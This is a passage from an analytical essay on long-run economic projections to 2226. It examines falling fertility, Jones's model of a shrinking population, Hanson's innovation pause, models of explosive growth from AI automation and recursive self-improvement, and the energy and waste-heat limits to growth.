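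Rennert and colleagues removed the most extreme futures. They noted that no country in their historical data had grown by more than 3% a year for a century. They capped each country's simulated growth at the fastest rate any country had sustained over the same number of years, or at 5.1% a year, whichever was higher. Over 50 years the cap is 7% a year, which Equatorial Guinea achieved between 1958 and 2008. Growth at that rate multiplies income about 30 times, and an economy growing by 30% a year would grow as much in 13 years. The team also left out one economist's answers because they included events that would end civilisation.

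Both choices are reasonable for climate policy, and the caps affected less than 1% of the simulated figures at either end. But the choices make these projections conditional on nothing causing explosive growth or a global collapse, so the small share of very fast growth in the results is not evidence that explosive growth is unlikely. A reader who thinks AI has a 90% chance of transforming the economy by 2126 can still use the projections for the 10% chance that it doesn't, and for the years before advanced AI arrives.

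The team relied entirely on experts for its emissions projections, because new technology and climate policy may take emissions well outside the range of past experience. The experts disagreed widely even about the near future. On the median path for economic growth, their median forecasts for 2050 ranged from 15 to 45 billion tons of carbon dioxide a year, or from a cut of more than half to a rise of over 30%.

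### Fewer than two children per woman

A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself without immigration. The extra 0.1 makes up for girls who die before they can have children and for the slight surplus of boys at birth. *The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones, 2022) cites United Nations figures from 2019 that put fertility at 1.8 in the United States, 1.7 in China, 1.4 in Japan and 1.3 in Italy and Spain. China's rate has since fallen to about 1.0.

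Small shortfalls in fertility add up over generations. If women have 1.6 children on average, each generation is about 76% of the size of the one before it (1.6 divided by 2.1). If the world's population peaks at 10 billion in the early 2080s, there is time for about five generations of 29 years before 2226.

| Children per woman | Next generation, as a share of this one | Population after five generations |
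|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 100% | 10 billion |
| 1.9 | 90% | 6.1 billion |
| 1.6 | 76% | 2.6 billion |
| 1.4 | 67% | 1.3 billion |
| 1.2 | 57% | 0.6 billion |

These figures are rough because they ignore longer lives and the time the age structure takes to adjust, but they show how much the projection to 2300 depends on its fertility assumption. For the population to fall only from about 10 billion to 7.5 billion over two centuries, women would have to average almost two children, or somewhat fewer if people live much longer. That is well above the rate in most rich countries today. In *After the Spike* (2025), the economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso argue that the population will peak within decades and then shrink, and that there is no reason to expect it to settle at a new level.

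The opposite assumption, that fertility will stay at 1.6 for five generations, is also bold. Nobody in 1876 could have predicted today's birth rates from those of the time. The strongest reason for expecting the population to decline is that fertility has fallen below replacement in very different countries and has mostly stayed there. Jones points out that families have no particular reason to treat two children as a lower limit, even though the population eventually shrinks if they average fewer.

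### Jones's model of a shrinking population

Jones, an economist at Stanford, works out what many growth models imply for living standards if the population keeps falling. Economists built these models for constant or growing populations. In them, people become richer because someone discovers new ideas, and an idea can benefit everyone at once, so more people means more ideas and higher incomes for all.

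In the simplest version, output is Y = A^σ × N, where A is the stock of ideas, N is the population and σ measures how much ideas raise output. The stock of ideas grows at a rate proportional to N. If the population stays constant, income per person grows at a constant rate forever. If the population shrinks at a constant rate η, the growth rate of income per person falls at the same rate, and income per person eventually levels off at its starting level multiplied by e^(g/η), where g is its initial growth rate.

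If the population falls by 1% a year forever, the total years lived by everyone from today on will only equal those lived by a constant population of today's size in 100 years, so people can discover only a limited number of ideas. If income per head initially grows by 1% a year, it never rises above 2.7 times its starting level. Jones calls this outcome the Empty Planet, after a 2019 book about falling birth rates, because living standards stagnate while the population slowly disappears.

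His other version also takes into account that new ideas are getting harder to find. With parameter values from studies of research productivity, incomes level off only 60 to 90% above their starting level. The next table uses Jones's equations and the lower of those estimates to show income per head after 140 years, roughly the time from the expected population peak to 2226.

| Income per head after 140 years, compared with the start | Constant population | Population falling by 1% a year |
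|---|---|---|
| New ideas stay equally hard to find | 4.1 times | 2.1 times |
| New ideas get harder to find | 1.7 times | 1.5 times |

If ideas get harder to find, most of the slowdown comes as soon as the population stops growing. Whether the population then shrinks makes only a modest difference by 2226, but over a longer period it determines whether incomes keep rising at all. In almost every projection, the world's population stops growing by about 2100, so the model is more relevant to the next two centuries than the phrase "Empty Planet" suggests.

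Jones also lets parents choose how many children to have. They don't consider that a child's ideas will benefit strangers, so they have fewer children than would be best for everyone. Good policy can correct this and restore growth, but only if it comes early enough, which in his main example means before productivity growth falls below 0.1% a year. After that, even the best policies lead to a shrinking population and stagnant incomes.

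### Objections to Jones's model

Jones says his results are not a forecast and lists several ways they could fail. AI might make research productive enough for growth to continue with fewer people. Medicine might reduce death rates so far that the population grows despite low fertility. Groups that have many children might come to make up most of the population.

Another objection is that a smaller population would leave more machines and buildings for each person. Some economists have shown that this can keep incomes rising, but only if capital wears out more slowly than the population falls. Jones points out that populations shrink by perhaps 1% a year at most, whereas capital loses at least 3 to 5% of its value a year. People would therefore have to keep replacing their machines and would see no lasting gain.

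The model also assumes that everyone contributes to new ideas, when few people work in research. A shrinking country could keep the same number of researchers by giving more people the chance to do research. *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers*, a blog post about his work, mentions the talented people science has missed because they were women, or grew up in China or India before those countries developed. If the population falls by 1% a year, doubling the share who do research would keep their number constant for 70 years. This is the most convincing objection to the model for a forecast of 2226. Raising the share only postpones the problem, but a delay of 70 years or more covers half the time between the expected peak and 2226.

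The model may also be too optimistic, because it assumes that people never lose knowledge, although some civilisations forgot important techniques as they declined. If knowledge disappeared at a constant rate, incomes in a world with a shrinking population would eventually fall.

### Hanson's innovation pause

Hanson's earlier scenario described an economy of copied minds. In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, he now expects that, by default, the economy will decline and innovation will pause, starting in about 40 years and lasting several centuries. The world's population would fall until insular groups with many children, such as the Amish and Orthodox Jews, had grown large enough to reverse the decline. These groups would lose little by resisting innovation during the pause, because there would be hardly any to miss. He compares their rise to the spread of Christians, who also had many children,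 in the declining Roman Empire.

In the interview *Robin Hanson on cultural evolution*, Hanson says he took the link between population and innovation from standard growth theory. But Jones's equations describe a gradual slowdown. Suppose incomes are growing by 1% a year when the population starts to fall by 1% a year. A century later, incomes would be growing by 0.37% a year if new ideas were no harder to find, and by about 0.13% if they were. The lower rate is close to a halt, but only after a hundred years of population decline, and the world's population probably won't start falling before the 2080s. Hanson's date looks more plausible if innovation depends mainly on the countries that now do most of the research, because the populations of Europe and much of Asia will probably peak well before the world's. The essay *Considerations on Cultural Drift* gives his forecast as saying that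 innovation will stop in 50 to 100 years, which fits the model better.

The other part of his claim depends on how fast small groups can grow. According to *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, there were about 5,000 Amish in 1920 and 280,000 in 2013, even though many had left the community. Their population grew by about 4.4% a year. If that rate continued, there would be 2.8 billion Amish in 2226. At 3% a year there would be about 150 million, and at 2% there would be 19 million. Hanson's subcultures could therefore dominate the world by 2226 or still be small minorities, depending on whether they can keep up a growth rate that no large population has sustained for so long.

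There are good reasons to doubt that they can. A few hundred thousand people can live on farms and keep to themselves, but hundreds of millions would run short of land. Many would have to move to cities, with the jobs, schools and habits that have lowered birth rates almost everywhere else. *I don't think the Amish are the future of America*, a blog post replying to Hanson, attributes high fertility in such groups to keeping women at home and poorly educated. If that is right, fertility would probably fall as soon as women had other choices. Many people already leave the Amish, and more might do so if the group grew and had more contact with its neighbours.

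The subcultures could instead become more inventive. A group of a billion people would include many who were curious about science, and it would need its own engineers and doctors. Hanson's argument requires these groups to stay uninterested in innovation for centuries while remaining insular enough to keep having children. One large, fertile group that valued research would be enough to end the pause early. Still, his argument is a useful warning against assuming that population decline must continue until nobody is left, because the people with the most children make up a growing share of each generation.

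### Arrival before or after the population peak

AI's arrival date matters in these models because of where it falls relative to the population peak. If AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, the human population will still be growing. In growth models where AI replaces researchers, the supply of ideas no longer depends on births. Once AI can do research, the population could therefore shrink by three-quarters before 2226 with little effect on growth. If AI arrives in 2100, the population will probably have peaked only recently, and little will have changed. But if the population falls by 1% a year from 2085, it will be about half its peak by 2150 and a quarter by 2226. AI that arrived in 2150 would find an older, smaller population and slower economic growth, though it might be adopted quickly because workers were scarce.

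A shrinking population could also delay AI itself. Suppose that in 2085, building advanced AI still required as much research as that year's workforce could do in 60 years. A constant workforce would finish in 2145, but one that shrank by 1% a year would finish around 2177. If the remaining research were 120 years' worth, a constant workforce would finish in 2205, but the shrinking one would never finish, because it could do only 100 years' worth in total. On these assumptions, developers who haven't built AI by the time the population peaks may have missed their best chance for centuries. AI could therefore fail to arrive by 2226 even without a ban or a catastrophe.

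AI research employs a tiny fraction of the world's workers, which weakens this argument. Companies could recruit many times more people for it even from a much smaller population, and they can buy more computing power when researchers are scarce. A falling population would delay AI substantially only if research budgets also shrank, or if progress needed far more researchers than there are now. Most current forecasts also put advanced AI well before the 2080s, so this delay would matter only if they are wrong by several decades.

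## Economic models of growth once AI can do most work

In projections without AI, births limit growth, because nobody can turn this year's income into a larger workforce next year. Advanced AI could remove that limit by letting companies buy extra workers in the form of chips and electricity. Economists disagree widely about what would follow. Growth stays below 3% a year for most of this century in some models, even as machines take over more of the work, and passes 30% a year within a decade or two in others.

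### When output can buy workers

Economists often write output as Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3. L is labour, K is capital (machines, buildings and other equipment), and A is the stock of ideas about how to use them. Doubling capital alone raises output by only 23%, because the same people have to run twice as many machines. Doubling both labour and capital doubles output.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, assume that new ideas get harder to find, as in one version of Jones's population model. They write the growth rate of the stock of ideas, A, as a constant × R^λ ÷ A^φ, where R is research effort. The higher φ is, the more each advance slows the next one. The long-run effect of research effort depends mostly on the ratio λ/φ, which they take to be about 0.32 for the American economy. Doubling research effort therefore eventually raises the stock of ideas by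 about 25%.

While people supply the labour, their numbers keep growth moderate. If AI and robots can do everything that workers do, labour becomes another kind of capital, and the equation simplifies to Y = A × K^β. If twice as many machines and AI workers produce twice as much, β is 1. An economy that doubles both its machines and its research then produces 2 × 1.25 = 2.5 times the output. It can invest more relative to its size than before, so the next doubling comes sooner. Growth accelerates whenever β + λ/φ is greater than 1, which on these estimates means β above 0.68.

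That sum measures the economy's returns to scale, and small differences in it have large effects. The table uses a simplified equation in which the growth rate is proportional to Y^(c − 1), where c is returns to scale. Each economy is growing by 5% a year when AI takes over the work.

| Returns to scale (c) | At the start | After 20 years | After 40 years | After 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3: growth accelerates | 5% | 7.1% | 12.5% | 50% |
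| 1.0: growth stays steady | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.8: growth fades | 5% | 4.2% | 3.6% | 3.1% |

In the first economy, output becomes infinite in year 67, which economists call a singularity. Infinite output is impossible, so something missing from the equation, such as a shortage of energy, has to stop the acceleration earlier. Growth accelerates slowly at first, taking 40 years to rise from 5% to 12.5%. If growth began at 20%, the whole process would take a quarter of the time. A forecaster therefore needs to know the AI economy's initial growth rate, as well as whether its growth accelerates.

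### The long acceleration of the past

For most of history, extra output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. Growth sped up over the centuries, as models of this feedback predict. It stopped speeding up in the 20th century, after families had begun to have fewer children as they grew richer. Tom Davidson argued in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy that AI could restart this loop, because extra output could buy more chips to run AI that produces ideas. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, he tentatively gave a 30% chance of explosive growth this century if developers build sufficiently advanced AI.

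In 2000, Hanson fitted estimates of world output over two million years with three growth modes (hunting, farming and industry), each roughly a hundred times as fast as the one before. If a fourth mode followed the pattern, it might begin within a century, and the economy would then double in days. Hanson thought the evidence was weak, since the pattern contains only two transitions.

David Roodman, also writing for Open Philanthropy, treated history as one continuous acceleration. In 2020 he fitted a curve with random shocks to estimates of output going back about 12,000 years. His median projection reached infinity in 2047. He took this as a sign that the model must break down and did not offer the projection as a forecast.

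Both exercises depend on estimates of early output, and those for 5000 BC are mostly guesses about population multiplied by guesses about income. Erdil and Besiroglu find the overall pattern persuasive but accept that people can reasonably dispute how reliable the early data are and how closely a gradual acceleration fits them. With data this poor, a smooth curve and a few sudden jumps may fit about equally well, although they imply different futures. The best data, from the past seventy years, show no acceleration. Still, growth rates have changed enormously before, so 3% is unlikely to be a natural limit.

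### How fast AI workers could multiply

Erdil and Besiroglu also calculate how fast output would grow if AI workers were cheap but nobody discovered any new ideas. If the economy invests a share s of its output in machines and AI workers, output grows by more than 30% a year when an AI that does one person's work costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7).

One estimate of the cost of AI that can replace a worker is based on the computing power of the human brain. If a brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, hardware to match it cost roughly $15,000 in 2023. An economy that invests a fifth of its output, which is normal in Western countries, would then grow explosively. If the brain performs ten times as many operations, the hardware costs $150,000, and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. But the price of computing has been halving about every two and a half years. If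 that continues for another ten years, even the higher estimate falls to about $9,400, and investing 14% of output would be enough.

The calculation leaves out the cost of robots and the rise in chip prices if every employer wanted chips at once. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that all the computing hardware in the world in 2023 could have run at most about 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the American labour force. Chip factories would have to expand enormously before AI workers made much difference to world output.

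Other models also give high growth rates. In a 2001 model by Hanson, growth rises from 4.3% a year to around 40%, close to the rate at which computing capacity was then improving. In Epoch AI's GATE model (2025), spending on computing increases the share of tasks that AI can do, which raises output and pays for more computing. Explosive growth is possible in this model. The most extreme result is from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), which models research in several sectors at once, so that better software speeds up hardware research and vice versa. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, output reaches a singularity within six years when software research is fully automated along with just 5% of the work in other sectors.

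That figure matters because a small amount of automation outside software is enough in the model, since higher output also funds more research everywhere. It is far from a forecast for the world economy, and the result depends on how strong those links are, which nobody has observed in an economy of this kind.

### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) ask how much research it would take to make a hundred years of technological progress in ten. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They estimate that AI's research capacity, counting both better training methods and more chips, is growing about 25-fold a year. Once AI matches the combined effort of human researchers, total research effort would start growing at a rate closer to AI's.

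They allow for two kinds of diminishing returns. Researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work, so progressing ten times as fast takes about 21.5 times as much effort. Ideas also get harder to find ten times as quickly, so effort then has to grow by 40% a year instead of 4%, which multiplies it by another 29 over the decade. In total, effort has to increase roughly 620-fold. In their conservative scenario, training runs have stopped growing for lack of power and AI doesn't speed up its own improvement, yet research effort still grows ten-million-fold in a decade. By their equation, that would be enough for more than 300 years of progress.

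"A century in a decade" means growth of about 13% a year, which is slower than the phrase sounds. MacAskill and Moorhouse take normal productivity growth to be 1.25% a year, which multiplies productivity by about 3.5 over a century. Growth of 13% a year would produce the same increase in ten years. That would be extraordinary, but it is less than half the usual threshold for explosive growth.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, similarly expected powerful AI to achieve in five to ten years what human biologists would have achieved in 50 to 100, in his 2024 essay on biology and medicine, among other subjects, "Machines of Loving Grace". He allowed for delays that a simple count of researchers leaves out, such as the time it takes to grow cells and animals, run clinical trials and comply with laws. His company sells the technology he describes, but his estimate, based on how biologists work,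 is close to the one MacAskill and Moorhouse derive from a growth equation.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect an industrial explosion, in which robots build the factories that build more robots. In their toy example, an automated factory takes two years to build another one, and three-quarters of all factories are doing this at any time. The number of factories then grows by 75% every two years, or about 32% a year. The number of robots could grow faster still. A $100,000 robot that did the work of five full-time workers, each paid $50,000 a year, would pay for itself in less than six months, even with running costs of $25,000 a year. That return would fall as robots became common and the wages they replaced fell, so it describes the early years at best. The factory figure is more robust because it depends on construction times, and some factories are already built in under two years.

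### Weak links

The main argument against these estimates is that an economy needs many different tasks, and fast progress on some can't make up for slow progress on the rest. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call the slow tasks weak links. Their examples of work that people may keep doing for decades include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night and rewiring an old building.

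The strength of the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily more of one task replaces another. If it is 1 or more, infinite productivity at a single task would make total output infinite. Below 1, output stays finite until machines can do everything. Jones and Tonetti work out how much output would rise if machines suddenly became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed:

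| Elasticity of substitution | All tasks now done by software (2% of the economy) | All cognitive work (a third of the economy) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3, their preferred value | About 1% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

The 18% gain from infinitely productive office work is small partly because the calculation assumes that the people and equipment released from those tasks do nothing else. If all of them moved to the remaining work, output would rise by nearly 80% instead, which is still a limited, one-off gain.

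Erdil and Besiroglu use a similar equation to argue the opposite. They assume that machines take over 90% of tasks, that all resources move to the other 10%, and that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. Output then rises a hundredfold, which is enough for a period of explosive growth unless the change takes much longer than a decade. Their result differs from the 18% figure because the two calculations make different assumptions about how many tasks machines can do, how easily one task can replace another, and whether resources can move.

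Jones and Tonetti then let automation proceed over time, in research as well as production. In one version, machines keep improving relative to people at their average past pace in American business. Growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%. In the other version, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2%, reaches nearly 10% by 2040, and goes to infinity before 2060 if machines can eventually do every task. If people must always do 3% of the tasks, growth in both versions eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their jobs. In the slower version, growth over the next 75 years would look the same whether or not machines can eventually do every task.

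These simulations have weaknesses. Jones and Tonetti estimated the pace of past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each year, which they call heroic. If automation went half as fast as ChatGPT's answers imply, their estimate of how much faster machines improve than people in American business drops from 3.6% a year to 0.1%. The faster version also starts with growth at about twice its actual rate. In the slower version, where the share of work left to people shrinks towards zero without reaching it, growth climbs over a very long time towards 19% a year, but only if the population grows by 1% a year forever. With a constant population, the same formula gives long-run growth of zero.

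Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously they take weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, thinks the vast majority of weak links must be eliminated before growth speeds up, which delays the large gains. Optimists mostly accept the weak-link argument but expect faster automation. Bayesian Investor, a blogger who heard Jones speak, replies in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) that growth will reach at least 30% by 2040 because automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine. Davidson and colleagues likewise find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if machines take over new tasks fast enough. Jones also thinks weak links may make the dangers arrive sooner. An AI that is superhuman only at programming may do little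 for total output, but someone could use it to attack the financial system.

The disagreement is therefore about whether machines will learn the last few percent of tasks, and how quickly. Past data can't settle this because the machines they cover could each do only a narrow range of jobs, whereas explosive growth in the models depends on one kind of AI that can learn almost any job.

### Experiments, laws and customers

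Research has weak links too. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises work by the economist Benjamin Jones, who argues that if some steps of research are hard to speed up, they limit how much AI can contribute to the whole. For example, adding researchers doesn't shorten a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years.

MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on choosing the best experiments and learning as much as possible from the results. It could also replace some experiments with simulations. They add that average progress doesn't depend on the slowest field, so mathematics, computer science and computational biology could supply a century's progress even if medicine supplied none. This is where they differ most from Jones and Tonetti. Average progress is the right measure if fast fields can substitute for slow ones,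 but if people need progress in all of them, the slow fields limit the overall benefit.

MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the increase in research effort they require to 10,000-fold to allow for experiments and equipment, and still think a century of technological progress in a decade is more likely than not. In a footnote, they consider a less favorable equation, in which extra researchers soon have little to do until experiments finish. Under this equation, a ten-million-fold increase in effort gives productivity growth of just under 20% a year, even if ideas never get harder to find. They concede that the case is no longer clear if ideas do get harder to find. Their forecast therefore depends heavily on how much research can be done in parallel, which nobody knows for AI.

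Governments could also slow growth by limiting large training runs, requiring human supervision in hospitals and courts, or restricting the data that developers use. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because the gains would be so large and the cost of building AI keeps falling. Britain banned the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery during the industrial revolution, but people smuggled both out, and Parliament had abandoned the bans by the 1840s. The comparison is only partly helpful, because Britain was trying to keep other countries from using machines that it used eagerly itself, whereas AI regulation could come from people who don't want the technology near them. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. One country that allowed rapid growth could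 still come to dominate world output, so regulation would have to cover all the major economies to hold growth down for decades.

Finally, people have to want the extra output. When farming became far more productive, people didn't increase how much they ate to match, and agriculture shrank to less than 1% of the American economy. People may also prefer human teachers, nurses or musicians. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that raising everyone to the living standard of the richest people would multiply output many times over, even without new products. They also suspect that critics underestimate how well a truly flexible AI could do these jobs. The first reply is convincing for a few doublings of output, but less so for the many years of 30% growth that some models imply, since much of what rich people buy is other people's time or good land, which is in limited supply.

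### Whether AI research already feeds itself

The fastest models assume that better AI speeds up AI research enough to keep progress accelerating. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) tests this assumption by examining whether progress would keep accelerating if companies stopped adding staff and computing power. It would if each 1% improvement in algorithms led, through better AI, to a further improvement of more than 1%. If the further improvement is smaller, the acceleration fades, as growth did in the economy with returns of 0.8.

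They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In their rough calibration, the feedback becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%. In spring 2026, staff at Anthropic reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero, so each point had raised their productivity by about 9%.

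At 9% per point, a 1% improvement in algorithms leads to a further improvement of about 0.6%, then another of about 0.35%, and so on. The total is roughly 2.5%, so AI already more than doubles the effect of an advance, but the feedback is too weak to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, in which case the feedback would be even weaker.

But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return is increasing, and some of the evidence supports them. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months. Two of the co-authors, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a long and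 rapid acceleration.

METR later found that progress inside Anthropic had reached roughly twice its historical pace, which makes a strong feedback more plausible but doesn't prove that it sustains itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) tests for self-sustaining feedback with a reproduction number like the one epidemiologists use, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next generation of AI. But progress can be fast while the number is below 1, for instance because companies are spending more, and the number can pass 1 before anyone notices a speed-up.

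Even a self-sustaining acceleration could run into limits. Computing power for experiments may be scarce, and better algorithms may need ever larger training runs to be useful. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that such friction will keep progress closer to linear, because adding AI agents to a problem also adds waste and repetition. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely to accelerate first in narrow areas that computers can check automatically, such as programming and mathematics, while messier work lags behind. An intelligence explosion of that kind could coincide with ordinary economic growth.

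### Growth of 3%, 10% or 30% after arrival

| Yearly growth | What it would take | Estimates in this range |
|---|---|---|
| About 3% | Machines keep improving at their past pace, and people still do essential work | Jones and Tonetti, with machines improving as in past American business |
| About 10% | AI does most research, and slow tasks and experiments limit it only partly | MacAskill and Moorhouse's century in a decade, at about 13%; Jones and Tonetti's computer-industry version around 2040 |
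| 30% or more | AI and robots replace nearly all labour, and chips and factories multiply quickly | Erdil and Besiroglu; Davidson and colleagues; the self-copying factories, at about 32% |

Growth of about 3% a year has by far the most evidence behind it, but all of that evidence predates advanced AI. If growth stayed at that rate while AI did most of the work, people would probably dispute whether transformative AI had arrived. China grew at close to 10% for three decades, but this is only a partial precedent because it was adopting technology that already existed elsewhere. No large economy has sustained 30%. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century, but they warn against confidence in that estimate because it relies on applying the models far beyond the conditions economists have tested.

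Growth of 30% is also more plausible as a peak than as a permanent rate, because physical limits would eventually stop it. Growth below 3% is possible if people keep doing a few essential tasks indefinitely and the rest of the economy has already gained what it can from automation.

A later arrival could make growth either faster or slower. AI that arrived in 2050 would probably run on much cheaper chips than AI that arrived in 2030, and better robots would already be available, so output could accelerate sooner after arrival. But MacAskill and Moorhouse's fastest scenario assumes an early arrival, while companies can still make training runs a thousand times larger. If AI matched human researchers only after that expansion had ended, its research effort would grow about fivefold a year instead of 25-fold. For arrival in 2100 or 2150, nobody can say which effect would be larger, because neither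 chip prices nor the growth in training runs can safely be projected that far.

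## Physical limits and the arrival date: a worked calculation to 2226

Growth of 30% a year cannot continue forever. If it stops at a physical limit, a delay in AI's arrival makes no lasting difference to the size of the economy. Three measured quantities and a few assumptions are enough to estimate whether the economy will have reached such a limit by 2226.

### Two ceilings on energy

Almost everything an economy does uses energy. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) puts world energy use at 633 exajoules a year, an average of about 2 × 10^13 watts. Sunlight reaches Earth at about 1.7 × 10^17 watts, some 8,600 times current use. The Sun's total output is about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, or 19 trillion times current use.

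Energy use that grows at a yearly rate g takes ln(M) ÷ ln(1 + g) years to reach M times its starting level. The table gives this time for both ceilings.

| Ceiling | Compared with today's energy use | Growth of 2% | Growth of 10% | Growth of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 8,600 times | 460 years | 95 years | 35 years |
| The Sun's total output | 19 trillion times | 1,540 years | 320 years | 117 years |

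The Sun emits about two billion times as much energy as Earth receives, but at 30% growth a year the economy would need only 82 more years to use all of it. Measurement errors hardly matter at that rate, because the economy would reach a ceiling twice as high less than three years later.

Nuclear fusion would not remove the problem. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the deuterium in the oceans, a fuel for fusion, could supply the world for about 25 billion years at today's rate of energy use. If energy use grew by 10% a year, the deuterium would run out in a little over two centuries. They also simulate a world in which AI's demand for energy keeps growing by 15% a year, its recent rate, and solar panels cover the planet by about 2100. AI used about 1.5% of the world's electricity when its demand was growing at that rate, so the simulation is better as an illustration of compound growth than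 as a forecast.

### Waste heat

People could not use anywhere near 8,600 times as much energy on Earth and still live there. Nearly all the energy they use ends up as heat. The planet can lose that heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to get warmer to radiate more. Energy use today adds only about 0.04 watts of heat per square metre of Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases people have emitted, according to *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024).

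The heat a planet radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. In Balbi and Lingam's simple climate model, the temperature therefore rises by a factor of (1 + H/S)^(1/4), where H is the heat from energy use and S is the sunlight the planet absorbs, about 70% of what arrives. One of their thresholds is a warming of about 6°C, at which some ecological models show biodiversity collapsing worldwide. Reaching it would require H to be about 8% of S, or roughly 500 times today's energy use. The economy would reach that level in about 310 years at 2% growth, 65 years at 10% and 24 years at 30%, well before it used as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun.

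Solar power heats the planet less than fusion or fossil fuels, because most of the sunlight that panels collect would have warmed Earth anyway. But dark panels also absorb light that the ground would have reflected. In Balbi and Lingam's model, perfect panels add about 0.3 watts of heat for each watt they collect. Real panels waste much of the light they absorb, so their advantage is smaller. Covering the whole planet with even perfect panels would warm it by about 27°C, so people could not live on an Earth that reached the sunlight ceiling.

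Other researchers choose different thresholds but get similar dates. Tom Murphy, a physicist at the University of California San Diego, calculates in *Limits to economic growth* that if energy use grew by 2.3% a year, the heat would boil the oceans in just over 400 years. He offers the figure to show that such growth cannot continue. Abbot and Malani (2025), in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, use results from more detailed climate models, in which extra heat sets off a runaway greenhouse effect, and get about 300 years. They add that even blocking all sunlight would postpone the limit only slightly. Hein and Rudelle (2020), in *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth*, allow 7°C of warming from greenhouse gases and waste heat together, and find that an economy growing by 2% a year reaches it within a few centuries at best.

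In *Waste-Heat and Economic Growth in the Very Long Run*, Curtis and Lugauer (2025) model economic growth with damage from waste heat and find that growth can last only if people do something about the heat. The obvious remedy is to move industry into space, where it can radiate its heat without warming Earth.

### The five arrival cases in 2226

Suppose output grows by 2% a year until advanced AI arrives, and by 3%, 10% or 30% a year from then on. Energy use rises in proportion to output. Industry can expand into space until it uses all the energy the Sun emits, and then growth stops. The table shows output in 2226 compared with 2026.

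| Arrival | 3% after arrival | 10% after arrival | 30% after arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 355 times | 140 million times | 19 trillion times (the Sun's output, reached in 2146) |
| 2050 | 292 times | 31 million times | 19 trillion times (reached in 2165) |
| 2100 | 179 times | 710,000 times | 19 trillion times (reached in 2211) |
| 2150 | 110 times | 16,000 times | 5.3 billion times |
| Not by 2226 | 52 times | 52 times | 52 times |

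If AI arrives in 2100 instead of 2030, economic output in 2226 is about half as large with 3% growth and about 1/200 as large with 10% growth. With 30% growth, the delay makes no difference in 2226 because both economies have already reached the limit set by the Sun's energy output. If AI arrives in 2150, an economy growing at 30% reaches that limit about thirty years after 2226.

The arrival date therefore matters most at intermediate growth rates. Each year of delay replaces a year of fast growth with a year of 2% growth, so delay shrinks the final economy more when growth is faster, but only while the economy is below the ceiling. The gap between arrival in 2030 and arrival in 2100 is widest at about 17% a year, when the earlier economy just reaches the Sun's output in 2226 and is some 13,000 times as large as the later one. Above 17% the later economy starts to catch up, and by about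 26% the gap has closed.

If industry stays on Earth, the arrival date stops mattering at 10% too. The next table shows when each economy reaches the two limits on Earth.

| Arrival | 6°C of waste-heat warming, 10% growth | All of Earth's sunlight, 10% growth | 6°C of waste-heat warming, 30% growth | All of Earth's sunlight, 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2094 | 2124 | 2053 | 2064 |
| 2050 | 2110 | 2140 | 2072 | 2083 |
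| 2100 | 2150 | 2180 | 2118 | 2129 |
| 2150 | 2189 | 2219 | 2164 | 2175 |

Every date in the table is before 2226. By then, all eight economies have stopped growing and are the same size, whether people stop at 6°C of warming or somehow use as much energy as Earth receives.

An economy growing at 3% a year does not reach either limit by 2226. If advanced AI arrives in 2030 and raises growth to that rate, the economy uses 355 times today's energy in 2226, enough to warm the planet by about 4°C if all of it comes from fusion or fossil fuels. Without advanced AI, growth of 2% would cause about 0.6°C of warming.

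Assuming 2% growth before arrival favours the late cases. In most models of a world with a stable or shrinking population, growth slows during this century. If it averaged only 0.5% a year before AI arrived, and 3% afterwards, moving the date from 2030 to 2100 would cut output in 2226 by a factor of more than five, instead of two. With 30% growth after arrival, the result would barely change, because the later economy would reach the Sun's output only about four years later, still a decade before 2226.
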